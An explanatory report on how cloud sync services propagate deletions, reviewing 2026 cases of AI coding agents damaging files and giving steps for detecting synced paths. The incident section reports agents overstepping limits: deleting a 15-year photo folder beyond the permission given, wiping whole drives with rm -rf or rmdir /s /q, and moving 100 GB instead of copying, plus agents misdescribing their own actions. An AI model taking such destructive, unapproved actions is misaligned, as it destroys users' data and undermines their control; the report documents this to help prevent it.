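These changes to folder locations led to a public dispute. In a widely circulated video, the author and commentator Jason Pargin complained that a Windows update would start OneDrive without a plain-language warning or a way to opt out, and that OneDrive would then quietly upload everything on the computer. TechSpot quotes him as saying that when a user tries to stop this, "everything on your computer is gone". Pargin said the only thing left on the desktop is an icon labelled "Where are my files?"

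Slashdot's *Everyone Hates OneDrive*, a summary from 7 January 2026, adds that users can download the files again but run into trouble again when they try to delete Microsoft's copies. Pargin thought that removing files from OneDrive while keeping them on the computer required a detailed guide, and that Microsoft had deliberately made the controls hard to find.

Microsoft's documentation explains the empty desktop differently. Its September 2025 instructions say that when a user stops the backup, the files stay in the OneDrive folder and no longer appear in the computer's own folder. The "Where are my files" icon, described in Microsoft's Mac instructions, is a shortcut to them. In the 2024 Windows instructions, the equivalent shortcut has a name such as "Shortcut to Documents (OneDrive)". Windows Central also concludes that OneDrive had moved the files, not deleted them.

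Microsoft's explanation accounts for the disappearance but doesn't address Pargin's complaint about consent. Someone who adds a Microsoft account to an existing Windows 11 installation gets an option to save files only to the PC, though Windows Central calls it easy to miss. During a clean installation with a Microsoft account, Windows shows a notice that it will back up files and photos to OneDrive, with no option to keep them local. Ask Leo!'s *The Problem With OneDrive Backup* reports that its writer has sometimes found the feature turned on without his asking. Pargin was therefore largely right about the missing choice, at least for some users, although Windows does give notice during set-up. His claim that OneDrive uploads everything was too broad, because folder backup covers only certain folders.

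TechSpot goes further than Microsoft's documentation and claims that disabling the backup can sometimes remove files from both the computer and the cloud, but it does not explain how. Many permanent losses more likely happen because the user deletes something after turning the backup off. The desktop looks empty, so the user believes Microsoft has taken the files and deletes what appears to be Microsoft's copy. If the files had only moved into the OneDrive folder, that was the real copy. If the user had downloaded them again into a folder that OneDrive still syncs, deleting them online also removes the downloaded files.

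The anonymous user who emptied OneDrive in 2024 made a similar mistake while trying to stop it from backing up the whole computer. An agent asked to "get my files out of OneDrive" should copy the files outside the sync root and verify the copy before changing the backup setting or deleting anything.

### OneDrive's new sync engine on the Mac

In 2026 Microsoft began replacing the sync engine that OneDrive uses on macOS. It announced the new Native Sync Engine on its blog on 10 June, initially for members of its Insiders testing programme. Microsoft's *OneDrive macOS Native Sync Engine* (2026), a notice to administrators updated on 24 August, scheduled the general rollout from early September to late November. Eligible Macs upgrade automatically, so two Macs in the same office may run different engines during the rollout.

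According to both announcements, the upgrade does not change Files On-Demand, and nothing in them suggests that deletion works differently. The upgrade mainly changes where OneDrive stores data on the disk, which could mislead an agent that searches for duplicates or large hidden folders.

The old design dates from 2022, when Microsoft moved OneDrive to File Provider, Apple's system for connecting cloud storage to the Finder. To avoid rewriting OneDrive's engine, Microsoft added a hidden cache folder that mirrored the user's OneDrive. Microsoft explained in an earlier post that the two copies of a file were clones, which shared the same stored data and took up no additional space. A program that compares file names and sizes would still report a complete duplicate. Deleting the duplicate would free little or no space and might disrupt syncing.

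With the new engine, as Microsoft explains, the hidden folders contain mostly metadata, such as records of file names and sync states. They still hold some file content:

- Files that the user has created or changed but OneDrive has not yet uploaded. OneDrive removes these copies once the files have synced.
- OneNote shortcuts and similar link files, which are usually a few hundred bytes each.
- Some macOS packages, which are folders that the Finder presents as single files. Examples are GarageBand projects and applications.

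An agent that clears hidden OneDrive folders would now free very little space, and it could interfere with work that has not been uploaded.

In the 2022 design, the sync root stayed in `~/Library/CloudStorage` on the Mac's home volume even when the user chose an external drive, and only the cache went on that drive. The new engine can put all of the OneDrive files on the external drive, if the drive and the version of macOS meet its requirements. A folder on a USB drive may therefore be inside OneDrive, and moving a file there may not take it out of the sync root.

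Users can tell which engine a Mac has from the version number on the About tab of OneDrive's settings, where a suffix such as "(26K)" indicates the new one. Each synced SharePoint library, which is a shared file collection, will also appear as a separate location in the Finder's sidebar, so older instructions to look for libraries under the organization's name will be out of date.

### Selective sync and online-only files in Dropbox

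In *What happens when I delete files and folders?*, Dropbox user newtonprints asked in about 2022 whether a folder deleted from one of two computers would remain in the cloud and on the other computer. Jay, a Dropbox employee, said it would not. To free space, Jay recommended making files online-only or using selective sync to exclude folders from a computer.

According to the University of Michigan's help page *Dropbox*, current in September 2026, an online-only file stays visible in the Dropbox folder with a cloud icon. When a user excludes a folder on a computer with selective sync, it disappears from the Dropbox folder on that computer. Users can make single files online-only, but selective sync works only on whole folders.

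In the shell, a folder excluded by Dropbox's selective sync looks the same as a deleted one. An agent that compares the Dropbox folder with an old file listing may wrongly report that projects are missing when they are still in the cloud and on other computers. The agent should check the Dropbox website or the client's selective sync settings before trying to restore anything. It also can't use `rm -r` to remove only the local copy, as selective sync does, because the client would then delete the folder from the cloud too.

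At Michigan, Dropbox folders that users have not excluded are online-only by default. Dropbox can also automatically make rarely used files online-only. With these settings, most of a large Dropbox folder may already take up very little space on the computer, so an agent would free little space by excluding more of it.

Not everyone can use both methods. One user, newtonprints, replied that the problem was that they couldn't mark files as online-only. Of the two methods, such users can only use selective sync, even if it removes more from view than they would like.

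Unlinking Dropbox should leave the cloud copies unchanged, since the client no longer has permission to change them, and files already downloaded should remain on the disk as ordinary files. Uninstalling should have the same result. Online-only files are the exception, as in OneDrive, so a user who needs them locally should download them before unlinking.

### Mirroring, streaming and other folders in Google Drive

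Google Drive has two modes, and deletions on the computer sync to the cloud in both. Streaming, the default, puts files on a virtual drive that looks like a separate disk, while mirroring puts them in an ordinary folder.

The user's choice of mode applies only to My Drive, the user's own storage area. Google fixes the mode for everything else:

| Files | How they sync (March 2026) |
|---|---|
| My Drive | Streaming or mirroring, as the user chooses |
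| Shared drives, which belong to a team | Streaming only |
| Other computers and backed-up USB devices | Streaming only |
| "Folders from your computer", such as Desktop | Mirroring only |

A computer that is "set to stream" can therefore still have mirrored folders. If a user adds the Mac's Desktop to "Folders from your computer", the files stay fully on the disk and also go to the cloud. The client syncs changes to these folders, even though the category's name suggests that they are purely local originals. Unlike OneDrive's folder backup, Google Drive leaves the folder where it is, so an agent can't tell from a path such as `~/Desktop` that the folder is being synced.

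Files in a shared drive appear on each member's computer but stream from one shared collection, so if a member with permission deletes a file, it disappears for the whole team. Mirroring My Drive doesn't create a full local copy of a shared drive, so an agent should not assume that the mirrored folder includes the team's files.

Some people expect Google Drive to warn them before it deletes the cloud copy, because an older Google program did. In *Cannot delete synced files without deleting from the cloud*, an undated post on Apple's forum, a user had just replaced Google's Backup and Sync with version 49 of Drive for desktop. Backup and Sync had asked whether to delete the file from Google Drive as well, but Drive for desktop deleted the cloud copy automatically. The user had chosen streaming but was deleting files from "local mac folders", which were probably among the folders that Google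 always mirrors.

One post about an old version is weak evidence for what happens now. The May 2026 version of Google's *Customize Drive for desktop settings* lists a notification about backing up USB devices but no setting for deletion warnings. Google Drive may still show such warnings, but neither users nor agents should count on them.

Disconnecting a Google Drive account that is streaming removes any offline files from the computer. Mirrored files should remain, because they are ordinary local files. Google instructs users to disconnect their account before quitting and uninstalling the program. A streaming user who does this loses the offline copies, but the files are still available on the Google Drive website.

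That is safe only for changes that have already reached the cloud. According to the March 2026 version of Google's advanced guide, streaming keeps unsynced changes in a local cache, and the user can lose them if the cache is cleared or corrupted. With mirroring, unsynced changes remain in the local folder even if the program crashes. Someone disconnecting a streaming account should therefore wait for all uploads to finish. The same applies before switching from mirroring to streaming, after which the old mirrored folder stops syncing.

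Streaming can also make files seem to vanish when nobody has deleted them. Google's guide says that streamed files are generally inaccessible when Drive for desktop is not running. On macOS 12.1 or later, where streaming uses Apple's File Provider, it says that users can open offline files even with the program closed. Another part of the guide says that the program must be open for offline files in streaming mode, so the behaviour on a Mac is uncertain. An agent that finds the virtual drive missing should check whether the program is running before concluding that the files are gone.

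### Deletion and storage optimisation in iCloud Drive

Deleting a file from iCloud Drive on a Mac removes it from the user's other devices too. Moving a file to a folder outside iCloud Drive also removes the cloud copy, as it does in OneDrive.

With Optimize Mac Storage on, macOS automatically evicts some files when the disk runs short of space. An agent can therefore usually free less space from iCloud Drive when a Mac is nearly full, because many of the older files may already be placeholders. Suppose a folder of videos is listed at 30 GB, and macOS has evicted all but 2 GB. Deleting the folder would free at most about 2 GB on the Mac but remove all 30 GB from iCloud. Evicting the remaining files would free about the same amount of local space and keep every video in iCloud.

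iCloud Drive can include the Mac's Desktop and Documents folders, so an agent can't assume that these are local. Signing out of iCloud is also a poor way to separate them from the cloud. The cloud copies should survive, but some files may leave the Mac, and placeholders have no local content to keep. Anyone who needs the files after signing out should first download them and copy them to a folder outside iCloud Drive.

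## Reported cases of AI agents damaging files in synced folders

There seems to be no published figure for how often AI agents damage files in synced folders. The evidence is mostly forum and social media posts by people who lost files, with some replies from developers' staff. These reports show what can go wrong, but not how likely it is. The incidents have three main causes:

- **Wrong target.** The agent deletes or moves something other than what the user meant. If the files are in a sync root, the client may propagate the mistake.
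- **Unforeseen propagation.** Someone deletes exactly the files they meant to delete, but doesn't expect the deletion to reach the cloud and other devices.
- **Unwanted transfer.** The sync client uploads or downloads files that the user wanted to leave where they were.

### Nick Davidov's family photos

In February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. Cowork is an Anthropic product in which the Claude model reads and edits files in folders the user chooses. dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files* quotes Davidov's posts in translation. He wrote that Cowork asked for permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and that he agreed.

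The agent then deleted a folder with 15 years of photographs from his wife's camera. In *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, Landymore quotes a screenshot in which the agent explained that its script had run `rm -rf` on the existing "photos" folder, mistaking it for a separate empty one. The command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Davidov described the mistake as a failed attempt to rename the folder.

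Davidov had given Cowork permission to delete only the Office files. Dartmouth's guide, *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, says that Cowork always asks before permanently deleting files. Cowork did ask Davidov about the Office files, but he doesn't mention a second request for the photographs.

The photographs weren't in the Trash, because `rm` bypasses it. They were also missing from iCloud, which Davidov said had already synced the new folder structure. The desktop was therefore probably in iCloud Drive, and the client handled the missing photographs like any other deletion.

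Nobody had set up Time Machine, Apple's backup program, on the computer, and disk recovery software found nothing. Davidov called Apple support, who pointed him to an iCloud feature that restores files removed from iCloud Drive within the last 30 days. He wrote that he was watching the feature load tens of thousands of files. iCloud had synced the deletion but still had the only copy of the photographs he could recover. If the folder had been outside iCloud Drive, the same command might have destroyed them permanently.

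The story was widely reported, but it is based on Davidov's own posts and screenshots. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* dates it to 7 February 2026, calls it an allegation and lists a single news report, from NDTV. Other outlets repeat the same posts, but some details differ. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports over 15,000 photographs, while *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a blog post from the software company Docker, reports between 15,000 and 27,000 files. NDTV also reports that Time Machine failed, although Davidov wrote that it had not been set up. These differences don't affect the main sequence of events, but the number of photographs remains uncertain.

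### A backup request that moved a whole drive

On 10 May 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, asked the agent to back up a business software project from the computer's D: drive to OneDrive every 15 minutes. In the forum thread *Critical Data Mismanagement and Accidental 100GB Migration by AI Agent*, the user reports that the agent instead moved the entire drive, over 100 GB, into a folder that OneDrive syncs. Sales data and other business records disappeared from their usual locations, the sync caused conflicts, and only placeholders remained on the computer.

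A Cursor staff member replied that if the command had moved the files rather than deleted them, they were almost certainly recoverable from OneDrive. The staff member suggested downloading everything, checking OneDrive's recycle bins and then copying the files back to the D: drive. The user did not report whether this worked.

The thread doesn't include the command the agent ran, though the staff member asked for it, and it doesn't explain why the files were placeholders. Windows may have removed the local copies because the disk was filling up, but that is a guess.

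If the user's account is right, the agent chose the wrong target, which caused an unwanted upload. It also moved the files when it should have copied them, so the only copy was in OneDrive. Anyone who then saw 100 GB of unfamiliar files there and deleted them to free space would have deleted the business's only copy.

### Codex and the unexpected downloads

Another user installed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the code editor VS Code to work on a Python project. The project was in a business OneDrive folder, and a few days earlier the user had removed the local copies of many other OneDrive files to save disk space. During installation, Codex ran a set-up program for its sandbox, which limits what an agent can access. Soon afterwards, OneDrive began downloading hotel receipts, travel invoices and other files unrelated to the project.

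The user's post, *Codex + VS Code + OneDrive*, doesn't mention any request to the agent or any command it ran, and the user never got far enough to try its coding abilities. A set-up program that opened every placeholder in the user's folders could have caused the downloads, but the timing is the only evidence that Codex was responsible. The user checked OneDrive's activity, the running programs and Codex's settings but found no explanation, and the thread shows no reply from OpenAI.

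No files were lost, and the user could have made the files online-only again. The user uninstalled Codex anyway, because it was unclear which files Codex could access, and suggested that it warn people when a project is in OneDrive and Files On-Demand is on.

Sync clients can also undo an agent's work. In *File keeps reverting and losing all my work*, a Cursor user blames OneDrive for replacing an agent's edits with older cloud versions. *Cloud sync is the wrong storage layer for AI agents* describes OneDrive removing a folder an agent had just created.

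### Deletion commands that reached the whole drive

On 21 July 2026, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, was running scripts to download scientific journals. After a download error, the user told the agent to stop, delete the working folders it had created in that session and start again. According to the agent's explanation in the forum thread *CRITICAL BUG*, it ran `rmdir /s /q \`. On Windows, `rmdir /s` deletes a folder and everything in it, and `/q` turns off the confirmation. The backslash means the top-level folder of the current drive, which was C:. The command deleted the user's Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, along with parts of Windows, without putting anything in the Recycle Bin.

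The agent suggested looking for copies in OneDrive, but it is unclear from the thread whether the user had it. The user first described the loss as total and irreversible. They later posted that most of the files had been synced to the cloud, without naming the service, and that most of the work was recovered.

It is also unclear from the thread why the cloud copies survived. The computer froze during the deletion, which may have stopped the sync client before it sent the deletions to the cloud. If so, restarting the old installation could still have sent them, but a newly installed client has no record of the last synced state and would probably download the cloud files as new. Alternatively, the user may have restored the files from the service's recycle bin.

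It's also unclear whether the user approved the command. In the first post, the user wrote that the agent ran it without asking. Another forum member replied that Antigravity asks before running commands unless users have automated approval. The user then wrote that the tool asks so often during long tasks that people get used to clicking "approve".

A Cursor user reported a similar deletion in *Cursor wiped out my hard disk*. The user had asked the agent to put a copy of a GitHub code repository in OneDrive. The agent fetched the wrong repository, so the user told it to delete that copy and fetch the right one. The user said the agent deleted everything in OneDrive and on the main hard disk.

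While the user was trying to recover the files, the older versions disappeared too, and the user considers them lost for good. The user blames Cursor for this second loss, but also says that Cursor had already been deleted by then. A command that was still running, or OneDrive syncing the earlier deletions, seems more likely. The thread does not include a log that could confirm the cause.

Cursor's staff replied that they knew of this kind of bug. An agent on Windows may pass a command from PowerShell to cmd.exe, and these two command-line programs handle quotation marks differently. If the quotation marks around a path are mishandled, `rmdir` can target the top of the drive.

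In *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, an agent trying to remove a leftover folder called `_update_build` emptied most of the user's Desktop and deleted Documents and Downloads. The agent blamed broken quoting in its command. The user later put the loss at about 178 GB and had to reinstall Windows, but had backups. The agent ran the command without asking for approval under Auto-review, which Cursor's staff describe as the current default setting.

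That user didn't mention OneDrive, but with OneDrive's folder backup on, the same broken command could also delete the cloud copies if the client kept running long enough to sync the deletions.

### The same mistakes without a cloud copy

Around June 2026, another Cursor user made nearly the same request as Davidov, asking the agent to clean up a desktop stored on a separate 2 TB data drive. According to *Cursor Agent deleted all personal data on D*, the agent deleted everything except a few software development folders, and the user lost more than 30 years of files.

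Unlike Davidov, this user had no retention window in which to restore the files. The user mentions no cloud copy, and Windows had no previous versions. Recovery software found files of a plausible size, but none would open, and a sample photograph contained only zeros. A Cursor staff member said this usually means the data has been overwritten or erased, and that a professional recovery service was the best remaining option.

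The Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru, India, also lost files from local drives. The CyberSec Guru's blog post *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* reports that the society's project director used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clear an application's cache on 19 July 2026. The application ran in Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows.

The agent's command was meant to empty each cache folder, with the variable `$1` standing for the folder's name. Because of a quoting mistake, the system replaced `$1` with nothing before the deletion started. The instruction to delete everything in `$1/` therefore became `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything from the top of the file system. Windows drives appear inside this Linux system under `/mnt`, so the deletion spread to the C: and D: drives. A OneDrive folder on either drive would also have been at risk,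 even though the agent was working in Linux.

The society lost about 15% of its archive, including the only known photographs of some heritage sites. Recovery tools could still list the file names, but the contents were zeros. The CyberSec Guru attributes this to the solid-state drives, which can erase deleted data within minutes. Parts of the blog's technical explanation are doubtful. For example, it says the command had elevated privileges, but the command as printed runs under `www-data`, an ordinary account for web servers.

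### Deleting OneDrive's cache on Claude's advice

A person can also run a destructive command because an AI model identified the wrong folder. In cmdaltr's *I let Claude delete my local OneDrive*, a Mac user had two OneDrive installations after reinstalling the program. The installations' hidden data folders took up 145 GB, and the user asked Claude which one was still in use. Claude checked the folders' modification dates and sizes, then labelled one active and the other stale in a table.

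The labels were reversed and contradicted what the user had told Claude about which installation was signed out. The user ran `rm -rf` on the 93 GB "stale" folder, which deleted OneDrive's active cache, so OneDrive prompted the user to sign in again.

The files survived because they had already synced to the cloud, but any changes still waiting to upload could have been lost. The deletion did not spread to the cloud, perhaps because the client's records disappeared with the cache. cmdaltr points out that the user felt they were supervising Claude by reading its table, but had not checked which folder belonged to which installation. Comparing the folder's contents with the active OneDrive would have taken about 30 seconds.

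### When someone deletes the right files

None of these agent reports is a clear case of unforeseen propagation. The clearest examples involve people working without an agent.

*Be careful with Dropbox* describes a user setting up a new Mac with about 500 GB of files copied from another computer. Dropbox had already filled its folder on the new Mac with placeholders. The user closed Dropbox and ran `rm` on the placeholders, intending to replace them with the full files. The command was suspiciously slow, so the user stopped it after about ten seconds. By then, hundreds of gigabytes had disappeared from Dropbox, and the user's other computers had synced the deletions.

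The user restored the files through Dropbox's website, but the other computers had to download them again, and full recovery took two days. Closing the application had not delayed the deletions. According to the user, this was because Dropbox now uses Apple's File Provider, which can send changes to the cloud while the application is closed. Dropbox's patent instead describes a start-up crawl.

In a post on Microsoft's forum, *Unable to restore deleted files from C:OneDrive*, Bourgoin (2025) reported deleting a 47 GB OneDrive folder to free disk space, without realising that it held about 90% of the folders on the desktop. The files weren't in the recycle bin on the OneDrive website either, so a cloud recycle bin is not a dependable safeguard.

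An agent asked to free up space could make the same mistake with the same commands. The lack of a clear case may only mean that people report dramatic failures, such as an erased drive, more often than a folder they find missing weeks later.

### How reliable the reports are

People are more likely to post about an agent that erased their files than about one that tidied them correctly. Nobody knows how many agents work in synced folders without trouble, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the number of complaints. Some damage also goes unreported because the user never notices it or doesn't connect it with the agent.

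It can be unclear which program deleted the files. In *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, a user twice found a project's parent folder empty and asked whether Cursor, Claude Code or macOS itself was to blame. Cursor's staff asked which agent had been running, but the thread does not identify the cause. When an agent explains what it did, as in the Davidov and Antigravity cases, its account is a useful lead, but a log of the commands would be better evidence because a model can describe its own actions wrongly.

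The evidence is stronger where developers confirm a fault. In *Critical incident*, Cursor's staff call destructive commands outside the project folder a known issue. They say Cursor's protection for files outside that folder covers its editing tools but not terminal commands such as `rm`. A sandbox adds further protection on macOS, but Windows has no equivalent. In other threads, staff advise users not to let the agent work in OneDrive folders and to require approval for deletions.

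Codex users reported similar failures in March 2026. One user wrote in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* that they had asked Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project and lost 700 GB from the C: drive. OpenAI has since added stricter checks on risky deletion commands and further safety training, according to 0dev's *OpenAI mitigates Codex file deletion issue caused by GPT-5.6 models*, a machine-written summary that is weaker evidence than a statement from OpenAI.

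*Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, an experimental file system that holds an agent's changes for review before making them permanent. It also takes snapshots, which let the agent reverse its own mistakes. In tests on 11 tasks designed to cause hidden damage to files, agents corrected themselves in 8, and YoloFS kept all of the effects available for review. The researchers chose these tasks because they could go wrong, so the results don't give a rate for ordinary use. In a synced folder, holding back a deletion this way should also keep it from reaching the sync client until the user approves it.

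## How to find out whether a path is managed by a sync client

YoloFS is experimental, so for now an agent has to find out for itself whether a path belongs to a sync client. Before it deletes or moves anything, it can resolve the real path, compare that path with the computer's sync roots, read the files' flags, and check for a running client. These steps use only metadata, such as names, paths, flags and settings. Opening the files would make the client download any that are placeholders.

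If any check finds a sync client, the agent should treat the path as synced. If a check finds nothing, the agent should continue with the next one, because each check misses some clients.

### Step 1: resolve the real path

A path can lead somewhere unexpected. A symbolic link is an entry that points to another file or folder, and a junction is a similar link between folders on Windows. If `C:\Work` is a junction to a folder in OneDrive, then `C:\Work\plan.docx` is inside the sync root, although nothing in the path shows it. Python's `os.path.realpath` follows both kinds of link:

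```
> python -c "import os; print(os.path.realpath(r'C:\Work'))"
C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive\Work
```

On a recent Mac, the `realpath` command does the same:

```
$ realpath ~/Dropbox
/Users/ana/Library/CloudStorage/Dropbox
```

The safest method is to resolve any links in the path of the folder that contains the item, then append the item's name. If the item is a link, `rm` removes the link and not its target, so whether a client propagates the deletion depends on the link's own location. An agent that plans to delete files through the link should also check the target's location.

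Windows can also redirect the Desktop and Documents folders into OneDrive, through the folder backup feature, Known Folder Move. PowerShell can print the current location:

```
> [Environment]::GetFolderPath('MyDocuments')
C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive\Documents
```

PowerShell Gallery's *CloudFiles.ps1*, a script from a tool that manages PowerShell add-ons, uses this call because PowerShell looks for a user's add-ons under Documents. According to comments in the script, an administrator can redirect that folder without the user doing anything. The add-ons may then become placeholders, which PowerShell can fail to load with the error "Access to the cloud file is denied".

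Even commands that only read metadata can cause some downloading. *Getting Ready for Dataless Files* (2023), a post on a Mac programming blog, quotes Apple's warning that `stat`, the standard call for reading a file's metadata, materializes any dataless folders along the path. This downloads the folders' listings but not the contents of their files, and it can be slow. Listing an online-only folder on Windows can also fetch its entries from the cloud. An agent should therefore check whether the path it was given is inside a sync root before it lists anything recursively.

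### Step 2: compare the path with the sync roots

The agent now needs the location of every sync root on the computer. On Windows, the quickest source is a set of environment variables, which are named values that programs can read. OneDrive publishes its folders in three of them:

```
> Get-ChildItem Env:OneDrive*

Name                 Value
----                 -----
OneDrive             C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive
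OneDriveCommercial   C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive - Contoso
OneDriveConsumer     C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive
```

These variables cover only OneDrive. They may also miss SharePoint libraries, which OneDrive usually syncs to a separate folder named after the organization.

The Windows registry, a database of system settings, has a broader list. Microsoft instructs makers of sync clients to register their sync roots there so that other applications know which files they sync and can "respond appropriately". Each entry's name combines the provider, the user's Windows security identifier and the account, separated by exclamation marks. A value under `UserSyncRoots` holds the folder's location. The following command lists the entries, shown here with the long names shortened:

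```
> reg query "HKLM\SOFTWARE\Microsoft\Windows\CurrentVersion\Explorer\SyncRootManager" /s

HKEY_LOCAL_MACHINE\...\SyncRootManager\OneDrive!S-1-5-21-...-1001!Personal\UserSyncRoots
    S-1-5-21-...-1001    REG_SZ    C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive
```

The registry can also contain entries for clients that are gone. According to a reply in DeLorenzo's (2025) thread on Microsoft's forum, entries can remain when a registration failed partway or when someone installed the application one way and removed it another. Microsoft's sample client can also leave its sync root registered if it crashes. A leftover entry makes a local folder look synced, which is less harmful than mistaking a synced folder for a local one.

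The most direct check is to query the Cloud Files API about the path itself. Microsoft's *CfGetSyncRootInfoByPath function (cfapi.h)* describes a function that takes a full path and returns information about the sync root above it, or fails if there is none. It works on Windows 10 version 1709 and later. A similar function takes an open file instead of a path, and Microsoft notes that it needs permission only to read attributes and does not modify the file. A short Python script can make the query by path:

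```
import ctypes
path = r"C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive\Work\plan.docx"
buf = ctypes.create_string_buffer(1028)
size = ctypes.c_ulong()
api = ctypes.WinDLL("CldApi.dll")
result = api.CfGetSyncRootInfoByPath(
    ctypes.c_wchar_p(path), 2, buf, 1028, ctypes.byref(size))
print("result:", hex(result & 0xFFFFFFFF))
if result == 0:
    print("status:", int.from_bytes(buf.raw[:4], "little"))
    print("provider:", buf.raw[4:516].decode("utf-16-le").rstrip("\0"))
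```

For a file in OneDrive, the output might be:

```
result: 0x0
status: 1
provider: OneDrive
```

A result of zero means the path is under a sync root. Any other result means the query failed, possibly for an unrelated reason such as a misspelled path, so it doesn't prove that the file is local. The call passes the number 2 to get information about the provider, including the status used in step 4.

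Both the registry and the API are worth checking because one may list a sync root that the other lacks. A client can register through the Windows interface, which creates the registry entries, or directly with the lower-level Cloud Files system. Microsoft's *StorageProviderSyncRootManager.GetCurrentSyncRoots Method* describes a method that returns another list, which can also include older "legacy" sync roots.

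### Comparing paths correctly

Once the agent has the list, it should compare whole folder names. *CloudFiles.ps1* checks only whether a path starts with the same characters as the sync root, so if the root is `C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive`, it would also match `C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive-old`. That mistake would only make an agent too careful. The script also does not resolve junctions, so it would miss `C:\Work` in the earlier example, which is a worse mistake.

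The agent should also resolve the sync root's path, since it may contain a link. The comparison should ignore case, because Windows ignores it in paths and Macs usually do.

The check also has to look for sync roots inside the path, because a folder can be outside every sync root and still contain one. If someone has moved a Dropbox folder to `D:\Projects\Dropbox`, deleting `D:\Projects` deletes everything in Dropbox, even though `D:\Projects` itself is local. In the reported cases, the agents that ran a deletion from the top of a drive would have failed this check if the drive contained a synced folder.

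### Sync roots on a Mac

Most third-party clients that use Apple's File Provider have their folders in `~/Library/CloudStorage`. A listing shows which accounts are present:

```
$ ls ~/Library/CloudStorage
Dropbox
GoogleDrive-ana@example.com
OneDrive-Contoso
```

iCloud Drive keeps its files in `~/Library/Mobile Documents`, in a folder called `com~apple~CloudDocs`. Other folders there belong to individual applications. In *Backing up dataless files*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer gives the example of a WhatsApp backup of 19 files and 189 MB. To an agent looking for large files, such a folder could easily look like an application's local data.

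A path elsewhere can still be in iCloud Drive. If the user syncs Desktop and Documents, programs still find those folders at `~/Desktop` and `~/Documents`, so the agent should check the iCloud Drive settings or ask the user before treating either folder as local. macOS may also block a terminal from listing these locations. "Operation not permitted" means the check did not run, so the agent shouldn't count it as a negative result.

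The command `fileproviderctl dump` prints macOS's diagnostic records about File Provider. In *Error when materializing files*, a developer quotes output showing that an update to an item had failed about a minute and a half earlier with the message "Invalid argument". An agent can search the output for a provider's name and recent errors but shouldn't rely on its layout, because the output is meant for troubleshooting.

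### Dropbox and Google Drive

Dropbox records the location of its folder in a small text file called `info.json`. Instructions that Dropbox updated on 15 September 2026 give these locations:

| System | Location of the file |
|---|---|
| Windows | `%APPDATA%\Dropbox\info.json` or `%LOCALAPPDATA%\Dropbox\info.json` |
| Mac | `~/.dropbox/info.json` |
| Linux | `~/.dropbox/info.json` |

An agent can read this file safely, since it is a setting on the local disk and not one of the synced files. On a Mac with connected personal and work accounts, the output would look like this:

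```
$ cat ~/.dropbox/info.json
{
  "personal": {
    "path": "/Users/ana/Dropbox (Personal)",
    "host": 123456789,
    "is_team": false,
    "subscription_type": "Basic"
  },
  "business": {
    "path": "/Users/ana/Dropbox (Contoso)",
    "host": 123456789,
    "is_team": true,
    "subscription_type": "Business"
  }
}
```

The agent needs every `path` in the file, because each account has its own folder. Searching for a folder called "Dropbox" is less reliable, since users can move the folder and connecting accounts changes its name. The file gives the locations of the main Dropbox folders, so it may omit folders that Dropbox Backup monitors elsewhere, such as the Desktop.

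Google Drive takes more searching. In streaming mode on Windows, its virtual drive, often `G:`, shows up in a list of volumes:

```
> Get-CimInstance Win32_LogicalDisk | Select-Object DeviceID, VolumeName

DeviceID VolumeName
-------- ----------
C:       Windows
G:       Google Drive
```

In mirroring mode, the folder is usually called "My Drive" and is in the user's home folder. For "Folders from your computer", the agent has to look in the settings of Drive for desktop, because it can't tell from their paths whether they are synced. File names ending in `.gdoc`, `.gsheet` or `.gslides`, which the agent can see without opening a file, also suggest that Google Drive manages the folder, or did when someone copied it.

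### Step 3: read the flags on the files

The flags show whether a file's content is on the disk and sometimes whether the user has pinned it. Windows combines them into one number. Microsoft's *File Attribute Constants* gives the values, usually written in hexadecimal (base 16, marked with "0x"):

| Flag | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on data access | `0x400000` | Some of the content is not on the disk, and reading the file fetches it |
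| Recall on open | `0x40000` | The item exists only in the cloud, and opening it fetches at least part of it |
| Unpinned | `0x100000` | The content should stay on the disk only while a program is using it |
| Pinned | `0x80000` | The user wants the content to stay on the disk |
| Offline | `0x1000` | The content is in offline storage |
| Reparse point | `0x400` | The entry has extra data that tells Windows to handle it specially; links have this flag too |

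An agent can read the flags by listing the folder that contains the files:

```
> Get-ChildItem 'C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive\Work' -File -Force |
    Select-Object Name, Length,
    @{n='Flags'; e={'0x{0:X}' -f [int]$_.Attributes}}

Name               Length Flags
----               ------ -----
budget.xlsx         48213 0x20
contract.pdf       912004 0x80020
site-visit.mp4 4294967296 0x501620
```

The video's attribute value is the sum of `0x400000` (recall on data access), `0x100000` (unpinned), `0x1000` (offline), `0x400` (reparse point), `0x200` (a sparse file, which takes up less space than its size suggests) and `0x20` (an ordinary flag that backup programs use). The video is therefore a placeholder. The contract is pinned. The budget has only the backup flag, so it looks exactly like a local file even though it is also in OneDrive.

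The recall-on-data-access flag is the strongest sign of a placeholder, because only code running in the Windows kernel can set it. The recall-on-open flag appears only in directory listings, and its value, `0x40000`, can also mean that a file has extended attributes (additional metadata). The pinned and unpinned flags record what should happen to the content, so a newly pinned file may not have finished downloading, and an unpinned one may still be on the disk.

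The Windows `attrib` command also displays these flags. An agent should run it without `+` or `-` options at this stage, because changing the flags can make OneDrive download a file or remove its local copy.

On a Mac, the corresponding flag is `SF_DATALESS`, with the value `0x40000000` in Apple's programming headers. The `-O` option of `ls`, with a capital letter O, shows it by name:

```
$ ls -lO ~/Library/Mobile\ Documents/com~apple~CloudDocs/Work
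-rw-r--r--  1 ana  staff  -              48213  3 Sep 16:20 budget.xlsx
-rw-r--r--  1 ana  staff  dataless  4294967296 12 May 10:04 site-visit.mp4
```

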